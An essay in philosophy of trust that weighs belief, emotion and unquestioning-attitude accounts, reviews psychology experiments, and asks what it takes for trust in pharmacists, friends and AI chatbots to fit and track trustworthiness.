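A patient could study a chatbot's test results, conclude that it is reliable about medicines, and still be unable to trust it. Another patient could learn that her chatbot often gives bad advice and keep consulting it without worry. If trust is simply a belief about how reliable a source is, both patients seem to hold contradictory beliefs. But trust may be more like an emotion, in which case it can conflict with what they believe, just as someone can fear a spider she knows to be harmless.

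### What trust has in common with emotions

In 1996 Karen Jones argued that trust is an affective attitude, an emotion-like state that is not simply a belief. She described it as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with the expectation that the person will respond well to the thought that someone is counting on her. Jones later dropped the goodwill condition, but the claim that trust is emotional doesn't depend on it. Bernd Lahno defends a similar view.

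Jones and Lahno argue that trust is emotional in character because it directs attention, favours some interpretations over others and motivates action, as emotions do. A woman who feels afraid on a dark street listens for footsteps and ignores the shop windows. She takes a shape in a doorway for a man, and she walks faster. Similarly, a patient who trusts her pharmacist doesn't look for signs of carelessness. If he pauses before answering, she supposes that he is thinking, and afterwards she takes the tablets.

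Lahno uses the case of a friend accused of embezzlement. Suppose money is missing from a charity's account, the friend knew the password, and he looks nervous whenever anyone mentions it. A stranger would think he was probably guilty. Someone who trusts him hears the same facts, but she first notices that four other people knew the password. She sees his nervousness as the distress of an innocent man, and she offers to speak up for him without working out how likely he is to be guilty. Her trust influenced which facts she noticed and what they seemed to show, so it can't just be a conclusion she drew from them.

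Lahno is cautious about calling trust an emotion, and his caution seems wise. A woman may trust her sister for forty years and seldom feel anything about it, whereas people usually notice when they are angry or afraid. Unlike a fear of spiders, trust also places demands on people. Origgi points out in *The Duty to Trust and the Duty to be Trustful* that you feel pressure to honour someone's trust in you, and to give your trust when someone asks for it. Those who violate these norms may feel ashamed, and their victims may resent them.

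Beliefs can have the same effects, which also weakens the argument from shared features. A skater who believes the ice is thin will watch for cracks, hear a creak as a warning and keep close to the bank. Jones and Lahno therefore need evidence that trust behaves more like an emotion than a belief. The best evidence is that trust resists counterevidence and can persist, or fail to appear, against a person's own judgement.

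### Why trust resists evidence

Keren's *Trust and Belief* describes a version of the accused friend case that goes back to the philosopher Judith Baker. If I trust my friend to distribute money to the needy, I will tend to disbelieve anyone who says she has embezzled it, and not because I have weighed the evidence for her honesty against the evidence for her guilt. Many ordinary beliefs resist evidence too. If a stranger told you that Paris was no longer the capital of France, you would assume he was wrong, but you would have plenty of evidence for thinking so. People who trust a friend often have little evidence that bears on the accusation itself.

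Jones attributes this resistance to the way trust affects interpretation. She writes that the optimism in trust "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A person who trusts can therefore be fooled, because the truth may be something she is not inclined to consider. In later work, Jones describes "affective looping", in which emotions change how we interpret someone's words, actions and motives, and these interpretations then seem to justify the emotions. Fear and contempt tend to drive out trust in this way, while esteem and empathy tend to drive out distrust.

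A simple calculation shows how powerful a loop could be. Suppose two patients start with even odds that a new pharmacist is careful, and each sees him pause before three answers. The first likes him and treats each pause as twice as likely from a careful pharmacist as from a careless one. Her odds double each time and reach 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. The second once had a humiliating experience in a pharmacy and treats each pause as half as likely from a careful pharmacist. Her odds fall to 1 to 8, or 11%. Both can now point to what they saw, which is why Jones thinks that looping makes trust and distrust appear justified as well as causing them. She allows that loops of either kind can be good or bad, since some people deserve the distrust they get.

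Someone who thinks trust is a belief can accept most of this. People also tend to interpret evidence in ways that suit what they already believe, and the calculation would give the same result whether the first patient had a warm feeling or a favourable opinion.

Keren offers a different explanation, which treats the resistance as reasonable. He holds that trusting someone entails believing that she is trustworthy, and that this belief gives you a reason not to take precautions against her letting you down. Keren calls such reasons "preemptive", a term from Joseph Raz's work on authority. A soldier who receives a legitimate order has a reason to obey and also a reason to set aside his own view of what to do. Similarly, a person who accepts a friend's word has a reason to set aside other evidence. If a speaker asks us to take her word for something and we do, she can't then complain that we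 should have considered all the other evidence first, because she asked us not to rely on it. In a later chapter, Keren describes trust in what someone says as declining to rely on any evidence except the speaker's word.

This also explains Annette Baier's observation that trust is "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy before. Reflecting on good evidence normally strengthens a belief. But on Keren's account, reviewing the evidence is itself a precaution, so a wife who goes back over her reasons to think her husband faithful has already stopped fully trusting him, even if those reasons are all excellent.

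Keren's account fits the patient who takes a pharmacist's word without looking anything up, but it fits Lahno's case less well. The woman in that case trusts her friend and sees his nervousness as evidence of innocence. A reason to set evidence aside doesn't explain why it should look different to her. Keren allows that trust may include an attitude besides belief, and he seems to need one to explain this case.

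### Believing someone trustworthy without being able to trust

An emotion is "recalcitrant" when it persists despite a conflicting judgement. iCog's *The Cognitive Impenetrability of Recalcitrant Emotions* gives two examples: fearing a neighbour's dog you judge to be harmless, and being angry with a colleague whose remark you know wasn't really offensive. Beliefs don't usually persist in this way. Once you conclude that a shop is closed, you no longer believe it is open.

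Trust can be recalcitrant too. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes beginner rock climbers who have learned that modern ropes don't break in standard conditions and have chosen a sensible partner to hold the other end. Halfway up the wall, they still can't stop worrying about the rope and the partner. A well-known training method has them practise falling an enormous number of times until the worry goes away.

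Nguyen also lost his own trust in other drivers after one swerved across a narrow country road and hit his car head-on. He hadn't realised until then how much he trusted them. He still judged the average driver to be just as well-meaning and responsive as before, and he relied on other drivers just as much, since he still had to share the road with them. But he could no longer rely on them without constant suspicion.

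The opposite also happens. A woman may know that her former husband lies about money, and be able to list the occasions, yet feel at ease when he explains why he needs a loan. If her ease is a belief in his honesty, she believes both that he is honest and that he isn't. A simpler explanation is that her feelings haven't yet changed to match her judgement.

Jones (2012), in *Response to Nancy Daukas*, argues that recalcitrance can be useful. Emotions seem to form a second system of evaluation, only partly integrated with reflective judgement, so they can draw our attention to something that judgement has missed. If they always followed our judgements, they could never correct them. A patient might feel uneasy about a well-qualified pharmacist because she has half noticed that he never looks at his screen before he answers. She might also feel uneasy because of his accent. The feeling is a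 reason to look again, but she can't tell from the feeling alone which of the two she is responding to.

Defenders of the belief account can say that the frightened climber has a hidden belief that the rope is dangerous, alongside her acknowledged belief that it is safe. But the training counts somewhat against this. A hundredth practice fall adds almost nothing to the evidence that ropes hold, yet a climber who knows the figures may still need it to overcome her fear. This isn't decisive, because hidden beliefs could respond more to vivid experience than to figures. Even so, a hidden belief that doesn't respond to known evidence but changes with repeated exposure would behave very much like an emotion.

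Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, has a better reply. In the trust circle, a drama exercise, someone closes her eyes and falls backwards for the others to catch. If she believes that they will catch her, she may still feel fear as she falls, but she disavows it, as she might disavow a fear of the dark in a room she knows to be safe. On Hieronymi's view, she trusts the others fully and also happens to be frightened. This is convincing about someone who falls anyway, but less so about someone who believes that the others will catch her and still can't let herself fall. Hieronymi herself writes in a footnote that the frightened person is trying to win over "the part of you that does not trust", but that part need not disagree that the others will catch her.

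Keren can say that the climber believes the rope and her partner are reliable but fails to respond to the reason this gives her to stop checking. On this account she lacks trust, which seems right, but the account doesn't explain why she can't respond to that reason, whereas fear would.

### Trusting a friend while doubting him

The emotional view explains well how someone can believe without trusting. The reverse case, in which a person seems to trust without believing, has led some philosophers to a third kind of account. Richard Holton holds that trust is reliance from what he calls the "participant stance", which means treating people as responsible and being ready to feel betrayed by them. Trust in this sense requires neither a belief that they will come through nor any particular warmth towards them. In the trust circle, Holton says, you may be very unsure that anyone will catch you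 when you fall and decide to trust them anyway.

Holton's account explains why trust can feel like a decision. It also covers therapeutic trust, like that of the parents who lend their teenager the car. But it gives the wrong result for Nguyen after his accident. He still relied on other drivers and presumably would have resented one who was reckless, so by Holton's test he still trusted them.

Hieronymi thinks Holton has described something less than trust. Suppose you and I agree to meet for dinner. During the day you learn that all my friends are going to my favourite restaurant to celebrate a promotion, and you begin to doubt that I will come. You decide to go anyway, I arrive on time, and you tell me how you overcame your doubts. I would probably be more hurt by your doubts than impressed by your decision. Hieronymi calls what you did "entrusting", which means putting something at risk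 in another person's hands. She argues that full trust requires believing that the person will do what we trust them to do, and that we trust people only as far as we have this confidence in them.

She supports this with a second case. Suppose I tell you a secret, and you pass it on. In one version, I was sure you would keep it. In the other, I had doubts but told you because I thought friends ought to trust each other. The secret and the wrong you did are the same, yet the betrayal seems deeper in the first version. In the second, I can console myself that I never fully believed in you and chose to take the risk. This is some evidence that the more I believe in you, the more trust there is to betray.

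On Jones's account, someone who doubts her friend on reflection but remains optimistic about him still trusts him. Her optimism can survive her doubts, as fear may persist after a frightened person learns that there is no danger. Someone who has no confidence or optimism and acts out of duty doesn't trust her friend. Hieronymi would agree about the second person but not the first. Jones seems to be right about the first, because a friend who knew of this person's steady optimism would probably not complain that she didn't trust him.

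Doubt is harder to combine with trust when we want the truth from a friend. Suppose a friend accused of a serious mistake asks you to believe that she is innocent, not merely to act as if she were. Holton thinks that you can decide to trust her to speak truthfully and come to believe her as a result. Hieronymi replies that such a belief would be unstable. If you notice that you believe her only because you wanted to be a good friend, you will see that your reason has nothing to do with whether she made the mistake, and if you are rational you will stop believing her. Similarly, a patient can swallow a tablet to avoid offending her pharmacist, but that motive can't make her believe the tablet is safe.

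Keren makes a related objection to Jones. Whenever we take someone's word for something, we believe what they say. If trust were an emotion that merely tended to produce beliefs, we would expect exceptions, since people can feel fear without believing that they are in danger. He adds that someone who believes something on trust can usually say so without weakening the belief. "I believe it because Susan told me, and I trust her" sounds like a good reason if trusting Susan includes thinking her honest and well informed, but a worse one if trusting her is only a feeling.

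This is the belief account's best case, and it concerns the kind of trust that people place in informants. Jones could reply that taking someone's word is a special case of trust in which the emotion has produced a belief. But then a belief is necessary for this kind of trust, whether or not other kinds require one.

Hieronymi also has a general objection to treating trust as a feeling. We ask people to justify their trust, but not their hunger or pain, which they can only manage. Trust also differs from picturing a beach, which anyone can do on request for any reason. So she looks for the distinctive reasons on which a trusting belief rests. I come to expect that I will be at a lecture tomorrow by considering my reasons for going, not by studying my attendance record. She tentatively suggests that for me to trust someone is to form a belief about what he will do in much the same way, from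 his reasons, and above all from the reason my reliance gives him. Her objection works against treating trust as a mere sensation, but it is weaker against treating trust as an emotion. An emotion, unlike a pang of hunger, can fit or fail to fit its object, so we criticise people for fearing what isn't dangerous even though nobody chooses to be afraid.

### Following a navigation app without a thought

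A driver in an unfamiliar city follows her phone's directions and turns left while thinking about dinner. She has no view about the app's motives and would probably not say she feels anything towards it.

Most of the accounts so far imply that the driver merely relies on the app. Jones's optimism is about another person's goodwill, and Holton's stance is one we take towards responsible agents. Hieronymi says that treating a speaker simply as a reliable indicator means treating her like a good thermometer, and an app is presumably no more than a reliable indicator. Keren writes about trust in people, but his idea extends more easily to the app, because the driver might well believe that it is accurate and see this as a reason not to check the map.

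Nguyen thinks that the driver trusts the app. On his account, to trust something to do a task is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. This attitude has two layers. The driver is disposed to accept the app's directions immediately, and also to turn aside questions about whether she should. He compares this to a resolution. Someone who has resolved to run every morning doesn't reconsider when it drizzles, though she would if she broke her ankle. People have limited time and attention, so they need to treat some things as settled.

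The attitude can survive considerable doubt of other kinds. Nguyen imagines a researcher who studies how unreliable human memory is but still turns up for her doctor's appointment at the time she remembers. She trusts her memory because she doesn't question what she remembers on particular occasions. You can also still trust a friend's knowledge of films after catching him in one mistake about a cast list. You lose that trust only when you lose the general tendency to accept what he says.

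On this view, people can trust ropes, calendars and the ground. Nguyen quotes an earthquake survivor who found that "being betrayed by the ground underneath you" felt like the ultimate treachery. Nguyen suggests that we build such things into our own activity, so when they fail we feel much as we do when our hands shake or our memory fails. He doesn't mean that the ground behaved immorally. Others would say that we feel betrayed by the object's makers. That explanation works for a phone but not for the ground, and it doesn't work well for an old climbing rope, because the climber wants to know what has happened to the rope since it left the factory.

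Nguyen's account easily explains the frightened climber, who doesn't trust the rope because she keeps asking whether it will hold. The account also implies that a person who goes to the restaurant full of questions doesn't trust. Nguyen accepts this, and regards the trust circle as an exercise for people who don't yet trust each other. But his account seems to miss something about the accused friend. The woman who offers to speak up for him might question him closely about the password and still be on his side throughout. She differs from a stranger in how she hears his answers, not in whether she questions his innocence.

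The driver is a problem for the emotional view only if trust always involves a noticeable feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* treat it as fairly uncontroversial that trust can be unconscious, and Jones herself describes a "basal trust" that people seldom notice and that terror often undermines. Jones could say that the driver has a background sense of security, which would become obvious if the app sent her the wrong way down a one-way street. This is possible, but the emotion would then be hard to detect until it was gone, and the driver would be just as surprised if she had only an unquestioning habit of following the app.

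### One attitude or several

No single account gets all three cases right, so the word "trust" may cover more than one attitude. Nguyen presents his account as describing one form of trust, alongside the forms directed at people. Alfano's *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* distinguishes the emotion of trust, which we can feel towards a person or an artefact, from a trusting relationship, which he doubts we can have with an artefact. It also distinguishes both from the act of putting one's trust in someone, which the emotion usually but not always accompanies. A person who trusts a doubtful friend may perform the act without the emotion, and the climber can't summon the emotion despite having every reason for the act.

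Thomas Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, goes further and argues that there is no single attitude of trust to find, because people extend a simple notion to new situations without strict rules for what counts. He thinks that philosophers have disagreed because trust is valuable in two ways. Belief accounts concentrate on how trust helps us to get things done, which requires that the people we trust do what we rely on them to do. Accounts that make trust a stance or a feeling concentrate on how it helps relationships to flourish. These two values can conflict, as when strong evidence supports the charge against your friend. You then have a practical reason to doubt her, but your friendship gives you a reason to stand by her. Simpson therefore distinguishes trust that follows the evidence from trust that goes beyond it, and argues that our trust should normally follow the evidence.

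Pluralists about trust risk settling the argument too easily by giving each philosopher a separate kind of trust. Their view is more useful if they specify which kind is present in a given case. Trust in informants seems to be a mixture of belief and something more like an emotion. A patient who takes a pharmacist's word about tablets believes him, and her belief ought to respond to evidence about how reliable he is. The emotional part, which is usually present too, affects what she notices about him and how easily she can stop checking. The two normally support each other, but they can diverge when she gets new evidence, because she may revise her opinion in a minute and take months to feel differently.

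### Evidence from psychology

Psychologists have long made a similar distinction. *Trust (social science)* separates cognition-based trust, which rests on rational calculation, from affect-based trust, which rests on emotional attachment. This distinction became standard after Daniel McAllister's 1995 study of 194 managers and professionals. The study measured cognition-based trust by asking whether a colleague was competent and professional, and measured affect-based trust separately by asking, for example, whether the participant and the colleague could share their feelings and hopes.

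McAllister's distinction only partly supports Jones and Lahno, because it concerns what trust is based on, and a belief can be based on an emotional bond. For example, someone may believe a colleague is honest because the two of them are close. McAllister's questionnaire would also give a low affective score to a patient who barely knows her pharmacist, even if she relies on the pharmacist with complete ease.

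Experiments can test more directly whether feelings change trust. In *Feeling and Believing* (2005), Jennifer Dunn and Maurice Schweitzer reported five experiments on emotions unrelated to the person being judged. In the basic design, participants wrote about a past event that had made them feel a particular emotion, such as anger or happiness, and then answered questions about how much they would trust someone unconnected with that event. Because the researchers assigned the emotions, differences between the groups were unlikely to reflect how trusting the participants already were.

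Happiness and gratitude increased trust, and anger reduced it. Sadness, pride and guilt had significantly less effect. Dunn and Schweitzer attribute this pattern to what each emotion is about. People feel angry or grateful because of what someone else did, so they can easily mistake these feelings for a reaction to the next person they consider. Pride and guilt concern one's own conduct, and sadness usually concerns circumstances that nobody controls.

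The effects disappeared when participants were aware of what caused their emotions or knew the other person well. So a bad morning is more likely to affect what a patient thinks of a new pharmacist than of one she has used for ten years.

These results show that emotions influence trust, but that does not mean trust is an emotion. Anger affects many beliefs without turning them into emotions. The finding about awareness fits the belief account rather well, because participants seem to have treated their feelings as evidence about the other person and discounted that evidence when they recognized its source. A frightened climber, by contrast, usually knows why she is frightened, but knowing this does not reduce her fear.

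Later evidence on which emotions affect trust is mixed. In *The Influence of Emotion on Trust* (2016), Myers and Tingley used a game in which one player decides how much money to send to another, who may return some of it or keep it all. Anxiety reduced the amount people sent, but anger had no observable effect. The study didn't exactly repeat the earlier work, because it measured behaviour. How much a player sends depends on her appetite for risk as well as on what she thinks of the other player, so an anxious person might send less even to someone she trusts completely. The finding that unrelated feelings can affect trust therefore has more support than Dunn and Schweitzer's account of which feelings do so.

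## What it takes for trust to fit its object

Trust can be right about someone without being a response to what that person is like. In Dunn and Schweitzer's experiments, people who had just written about a happy event were more willing to trust someone unconnected to that event. Some of the people they trusted may have deserved it, but the extra trust came from the participants' good mood, so they would presumably have extended it to a less honest person just as readily.

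Jones explains what makes trust right about someone by comparing it with other emotions. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, she writes that fear fits the dangerous, shame fits the shameful and trust fits the trustworthy. An emotion is fitting when its object has the property the emotion responds to. In *Affective Engagement*, Pál-Wallin (2025) gives the example of someone who is terrified of a cocker spaniel puppy. The terror doesn't fit because the puppy poses no threat. Philosophers call danger the "formal object" of fear because all things worth fearing have it in common.

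*Rational Sentimentalism*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, explains that something is fearsome if it merits fear and funny if it merits amusement, which is different from causing those responses. Likewise, a successful confidence trickster inspires a great deal of trust without meriting any.

Fit also limits which account of trust can go with which account of trustworthiness. If trustworthiness requires integrity but trust is only the expectation of a good outcome, people who trust are responding to mere reliability. If trust is optimism about someone's goodwill, reliability alone can't make that trust fitting. Jones concludes that philosophers should work out the two accounts together.

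### Fitting, justified, useful and owed

An emotion can fit and still be a bad idea. If you meet a growling bear on a hike, fear fits, but it may make escaping harder. If your partner promised to collect you from the airport and went drinking instead, anger fits. Pál-Wallin points out that it might still be wrong to be angry if your anger would leave your partner in agony for a month.

We can judge trust in at least four separate ways. It is fitting if it is well-grounded, justified if good reasons support it, useful if it brings good results, and morally owed if the other person has a claim to it.

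Carter, in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, imagines someone who foolishly trusts the one honest person in a village of tricksters. Suppose she is a tourist who hands him a bag she could easily have carried herself. Her trust fits him, but she had no evidence that he was honest, she gained nothing, and he had no claim to her trust. In contrast, ten years of sound advice justify the regular customer's trust in the pharmacist who secretly stopped checking, but her trust doesn't fit him, it may put her in hospital, and he can hardly say she owes it to him.

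Trust can be useful without fitting its object. In a case adapted from a philosophers' example about admiration, an evil demon threatens to kill you unless you trust him. You would benefit enormously from trusting him, but his threat is no evidence that he is trustworthy.

A person can also owe trust to someone it doesn't fit. Jason D'Cruz recommends "humble trust", which involves being sceptical of one's own distrust when it matches an oppressive stereotype. Suppose a shop manager lets every new assistant lock up alone after a month, although most of them have stolen from her. Fairness seems to require that she treat an assistant from a stereotyped group the same way. If he steals too, her trust did not fit him, her evidence for it was poor and it cost her money, but she arguably owed it to him. One could object that she owed him only equal treatment, not a trusting attitude. Jones leaves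 open whether untrustworthy people can deserve trust on moral grounds.

Russell Hardin thinks it is always a mistake to trust an untrustworthy person, or to trust anyone for reasons other than evidence. On his view, trusting someone because it is beneficial would be like believing in God because of Pascal's wager. Jones replies that neither claim follows from the idea that trust fits the trustworthy. Trust in an untrustworthy person does not fit, but it can still be justified overall. Trust can also fit when there is no good reason for it.

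It is easy to confuse whether an attitude fits its object with whether it is morally right to hold it. D'Arms and Jacobson call it the "moralistic fallacy" to infer that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. A racist joke can be funny even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that a friend is innocent because suspecting her would be disloyal. The philosopher Vida Yao argues that D'Arms and Jacobson's arguments don't undermine many familiar moral assessments of emotions. Trust is a particularly delicate case, because honesty is both a moral quality and part of what makes an informant trustworthy. Even so, whether trust fits your friend depends partly on her honesty, and not on whether it would be disloyal to suspect her.

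### Trusting someone to make him trustworthy

Parents who lend a teenager the car to make him more responsible seem to trust someone who isn't trustworthy yet. Hieronymi denies that this is full trust, since the teenager could complain that his parents don't really have confidence in him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts her view with that of Victoria McGeer, who thinks trust is more substantial when it goes beyond the available evidence. Such trust involves hope, which can inspire the teenager by showing him what he could become.

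McGeer's view also suggests how such trust could be rational. Suppose the teenager has a 50% chance of driving carefully if his parents hand over the keys grudgingly, but an 80% chance if they show that they trust him. When they decide whether to trust him, the relevant figure is 80%. That figure reflects something about what he is like, so it is evidence and not just wishful thinking.

On Jones's definition, the parents' trust may fit their son from the first evening. A competent driver is trustworthy with the car if he would take his parents' counting on him as a compelling reason to be careful. A teenager who would respond this way is already trustworthy, though he has had no chance to show it. If he would need two years of practice before he cared that they were counting on him, their early trust doesn't fit him, but it may still be wise.

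Philip Pettit describes how trust can also work through esteem. Being trusted shows people that others think well of them, and they honour the trust to keep that good opinion. A teenager with only this motive might drive perfectly, but on Jones's account he would resemble the frightened assistant, because he would be responding to his parents' esteem and not to their dependence on him.

### What tracking adds

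A thermometer stuck at 20°C gives the right reading whenever the room happens to be 20°C. Similarly, a person who trusts everyone will sometimes trust the right people. For her trust to track trustworthiness, it must have the right object and strength, and it must depend on how trustworthy the source is.

Trusting the right object includes trusting it in the right domain. A chatbot that is excellent on drug side effects may be poor on tax law, and a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name. Even a good result can mislead people about what deserves their trust. Carter argues that when we trust someone to do something, we want him to do it because he is trustworthy. If a borrower repays a loan only because a third party threatens him, the lender's reliance has succeeded but her trust has not. She would be mistaken to trust him more next time because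 he repaid.

Trust can be too strong or too weak, just as emotions can be out of proportion. If a friend is twenty minutes late for lunch, annoyance fits but rage doesn't. In the earlier calculations, the chance of danger after a reassurance was about 1.4% with one source and 6.4% with another that withheld half its warnings. A patient who felt equally at ease after both reassurances would trust one source too much or the other too little.

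The last condition is a causal link such that the person's trust would fall if the source became less trustworthy. This normally requires that the change affect something she can notice, and that noticing it affect her trust. The link can fail at either stage. When the pharmacist stopped checking, his customer saw no difference. Another customer might notice that he no longer looks at his screen but think nothing of it. Paying more attention could help only the second customer, while the first needs someone else, such as an inspector, to reveal the change.

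Carter calls trust "apt" when it succeeds because of a person's competence in trusting. Tracking requires a more specific ability to detect changes in trustworthiness. A patient may be good at choosing pharmacists but slow to notice when one she chose has become careless.

### The same trust for different reasons

Suppose Maya and Ruth use the same chatbot for questions about medicines. It answers 90% of them correctly, and both women rate their trust in it at 8 out of 10. Maya has spent a year comparing its answers with a pharmacist's. Ruth has never checked an answer but likes its patient, friendly manner. If 8 out of 10 is the right level of trust for such a source, both women's trust fits it, and a survey of their ratings would show no difference between them.

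The company then switches to a cheaper model that is just as friendly but only 70% accurate. Over the next 20 questions, Maya can expect about six errors instead of two, and her trust falls. Ruth's trust stays at 8 because it tracks the chatbot's friendliness, which just happened to accompany accuracy before the switch. If the company had instead kept the accurate model and made it curt, Ruth's trust would have fallen and Maya's would not.

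Maya's trust tracks accuracy imperfectly, because she has to ask enough questions to notice a change. After three questions to the worse model, she still has about a one-in-three chance of having seen no errors. Ruth's trust could track accuracy indirectly if friendly models were generally more accurate, but a company can improve a model's tone without improving its answers.

Annette Baier proposed a test that helps distinguish Ruth's trust from Maya's. Trust fails the test if either party would destabilise it by learning what the other relies on to keep it going. Suppose the company relies on users like Ruth to judge the chatbot by its charm. Ruth would probably trust the chatbot less if she found out. Maya would have no reason to trust it less if she learned that the company relies on its answers standing up to her checks. The test is hard to apply, since a person who investigates what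 keeps her trust going may already have stopped trusting.

### Whether trustworthiness is the right standard

If trustworthy people are simply those who merit trust, it seems circular to say that trust fits the trustworthy. Some philosophers accept definitions of this kind and analyse value in terms of the attitudes that fit it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* explains. Robust realists, by contrast, think that values exist independently of our responses, as shapes do. A tennis ball looks round because it is round, and we can define roundness without mentioning how anything looks.

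Jones can avoid the circle because her definition of basic trustworthiness mentions competence, counting on someone and reasons for action, but not trust, so we can ask whether a pharmacist meets it before asking whether he merits trust. Pál-Wallin, who favours a fitting attitude theory, would reverse the order of explanation and say that a person is trustworthy because trust fits him. But something about the pharmacist must still make trust fit him, and his competence and responsiveness are the obvious candidates. The patient has to look for the same qualities on either view.

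Others deny that trustworthiness is the formal object of trust. They hold that it is a social status, and that where a community recognises people as trustworthy, others can rely on them without having to trust them. This is plausible for some everyday dealings. A customer who hands a prescription to a licensed pharmacist, for example, may never think about what the pharmacist is like. The case of the teenager's parents also seems to support the objection, because they trust him without regarding him as trustworthy.

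However, status does not always match trustworthiness. Zholia Alemi had the status of a psychiatrist without the qualifications, while prejudice can deny recognition to someone who deserves it. A patient needs a word for what Alemi lacked, and "status" is the wrong one. The parents' case is also compatible with Jones's view, because fit is a standard for assessing trust, and a person can trust without believing that her trust meets it. Similarly, danger is the standard for fear even when someone who is afraid of a spider knows it is harmless.

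Pál-Wallin himself objects to the idea that emotions fit by representing their objects accurately. Jones relies on this idea when she says that trust represents people as having a property. Pál-Wallin points out that fear of a bear depends on first seeing, remembering or thinking of the bear. These states can already represent the bear as dangerous, so the fear does not need to represent the danger again. Even if an emotion does contain a representation, he sees no reason why the accuracy of one component should settle whether the whole emotion fits. In his view, emotions express what we care about and are committed to, so whether they fit depends partly on the person who has them.

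Much of this is compatible with the view that trust can track trustworthiness, since tracking requires only that trust rise and fall with trustworthiness, whether or not trust represents it. Jones also makes trustworthiness relative to the person who trusts. A chatbot that passes on users' questions to advertisers may merit less trust from a patient who cares about privacy than from one who doesn't. Pál-Wallin's approach risks counting a follower's trust in a fraudulent guru as fitting because it expresses her deepest commitments. He can resist this, since he makes fit depend only partly on facts about the person who trusts. But he then needs to explain how much the guru's fraud matters, and dishonesty seems enough on its own to make trust in someone's word unfitting.

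Trust resists evidence, partly through affective looping, so it seems badly suited to tracking trustworthiness. This is the most troubling objection to the idea that trust can track it.

Some resistance to evidence of error is helpful, though, because good sources make mistakes. Suppose a pharmacist is either careful and gets 5% of answers wrong, or careless and gets 40% wrong, and a patient is 95% sure that he is careful. If she catches him in one error, she should still think it about 70% likely that he is careful. After a second error in a row, the figure falls to about 23%, and after a third to under 4%. Her trust would therefore track his reliability more closely if it gave way at the second or third mistake rather than the first.

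The objection succeeds against the trust of someone who explains away every error. If the patient treats each mistake as equally likely from a careful pharmacist and a careless one, her confidence stays at 95% however many mistakes she sees. The objection may also succeed against complete trust, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who updates her estimate as evidence comes in seems to trust only partially. But a patient can stop checking individual answers and still be ready to reconsider when something goes badly wrong, as Nguyen's account allows. Such trust can track large changes in trustworthiness while missing small ones.

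### What can fit an AI system

If full emotional trust responds to someone's goodwill, or to their being moved by our dependence on them, it never fits a chatbot that has no goodwill and can't be moved. A farmer whose crops are saved by rain can fittingly feel relieved, but not grateful to the rain, however much it helps. A more accurate chatbot likewise merits more confidence, but not the feeling that it is looking out for you. It is also fitting to be wary of an inaccurate chatbot, but not to suspect it of meaning you harm if it has no will.

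The patient can then calibrate only her confidence in the chatbot's performance. For a question about two tablets, that may be all she needs. Emotional trust becomes a problem when it leads her to expect more than the chatbot's record supports. If she feels that the chatbot is on her side, she may assume it would warn her about drowsiness before a night drive without her asking, whereas someone who knew only that it answered direct questions well would ask.

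If trustworthiness is a thinner property, as it is for Gambetta and for Simion and Kelp, trust can fit a chatbot that has no motives. But the accounts of trust and trustworthiness have to match, so the trust that fits will be thinner too. A driver's ease in following her navigation app can fit a reliable app. Readiness to feel betrayed by the app doesn't fit, because its reliability gives her no grounds for thinking that it owes her anything. If a system did take people's dependence as a reason, as Jones requires, trust that includes this readiness could fit it as well as it fits a conscientious pharmacist.

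Parents sometimes trust a teenager in order to make the teenager more trustworthy. Doing the same with a chatbot would usually be pointless, since one user's trust rarely changes the model. Trust that doesn't fit a chatbot could still help the user. A patient who is too embarrassed to tell a pharmacist how much she drinks may tell a chatbot because she feels it is on her side, and so get safer advice. But the same feeling could stop her from checking that advice.

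## The cues people respond to, and when they mislead

Ruth trusted her chatbot for its friendliness because she could see its manner but not its accuracy. Most people who depend on an informant have the same difficulty. A patient at a pharmacy counter can see a white coat, hear a steady voice and notice whether the pharmacist looks at his screen. She has to guess from these cues how often he is right about drug interactions, because she would need the knowledge she came for to check his answer.

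In the research that Everett and colleagues review, people quickly judge someone's competence and morals from minimal cues, often automatically, and irrelevant features such as attractiveness can mislead them. People judge AI systems in much the same way.

### When a cue is evidence

A cue is evidence of trustworthiness only if it is more common among trustworthy sources than among others. The likelihood ratio applies to cues as it does to reports. If 80% of careful pharmacists ask customers about their other medicines, but only 20% of careless ones do, the ratio is 4. A customer who started with even odds should be 80% confident that a pharmacist who asks is careful. If nearly all pharmacists of both kinds wear white coats, the ratio is about 1 and the coat is no evidence either way.

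Careless pharmacists would like to pass for careful ones, so a cue stays informative only if something stops them from copying it. Often the obstacle is the effort required. Suppose a pharmacist's job is worth three years of effort. An able, diligent student can get a licence in two years, while someone without those qualities would need five. Only the able, diligent student will study for it, so the licence distinguishes them. If forgers sold convincing licences for a week's wages, both would have one and it would no longer tell them apart.

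Other cues are hard to fake even though they take honest people little effort. Blushing, for example, is largely involuntary. A confident tone is easy to fake, but being confidently wrong can hurt the speaker later. A pharmacist may lose regular customers that way, so his confidence is better evidence than that of a stranger at a bus stop who will never see the patient again.

Language models have made it easy to produce some cues that used to take effort. A long, well-organised review of research, with citations, used to suggest that somebody had read the research, because there was hardly any other way to write one. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, point out that a model can now produce such text without anyone verifying it. After briefly trying the team's AI system for literature reviews, 22 of 63 participants said they would trust its summaries and reports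 without further human checking. This small survey asked about intentions, so it is only weak evidence of what people would do.

### Epistemic vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues argued that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Some assess the speaker's competence and goodwill, and others check what the speaker says against what the listener already believes. Their argument is partly evolutionary. If speakers regularly misled listeners, listeners would stop paying attention, and speakers would have no reason to speak. Since human communication has lasted, listeners must be able to filter what they hear reasonably well. Vigilance is compatible with trust, just as pedestrians on a crowded pavement trust each other not to collide but still notice someone who is staggering.

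Even young children show some of this vigilance. In an experiment that Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris reported in 2004, three- and four-year-olds watched one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them incorrectly. The adults then gave different names for objects the children had never seen. Children who could consistently say which adult had been right or wrong tended to accept the new names from the accurate one. The other children showed no clear preference.

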